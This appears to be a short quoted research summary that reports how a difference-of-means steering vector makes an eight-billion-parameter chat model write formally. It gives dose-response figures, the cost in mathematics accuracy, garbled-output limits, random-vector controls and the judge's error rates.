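> The vector makes an eight-billion-parameter chat model write formally. It is a difference of means over 300 pairs of sentences, and vectors computed from two separate halves of the pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.96. The researchers chose layer 14 using 50 prompts that they did not use again. They added the vector at every generated token, where it has length 3 and the activations have an average length of 20. They ran 200 prompts once each at eight normalised doses from 0 to 0.14. As planned, they fitted the curve only to doses with fewer than 10% garbled outputs, which left 0 to 0.10. Formal outputs rose from 8% to a ceiling of 90% (95% interval 85% to 95%). The 50% threshold is 0.061 (0.057 to 0.064), and near it an extra 0.01 of dose adds about 21 percentage points (16 to 26). All intervals for the curve come from resampling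 prompts. Accuracy on 1,300 mathematics problems falls by three points, the most the researchers tolerate, at a dose of 0.095 (90% interval 0.083 to 0.108). Garbled outputs reach their limit, a rise of five points, at the higher dose of 0.11. The working range is therefore 0.061 to 0.095, a width of 0.034 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.050). At a dose of 0.08, 158 of 200 new prompts (79%) gave formal outputs, compared with 6% to 11% for five random vectors of the same length. Against human labels, the judge had 3% false positives and missed 6% of formal outputs, with similar rates at doses of 0, 0.06 and 0.10. The percentages of formal outputs are not corrected for these errors. A table of counts for every dose accompanies the result.
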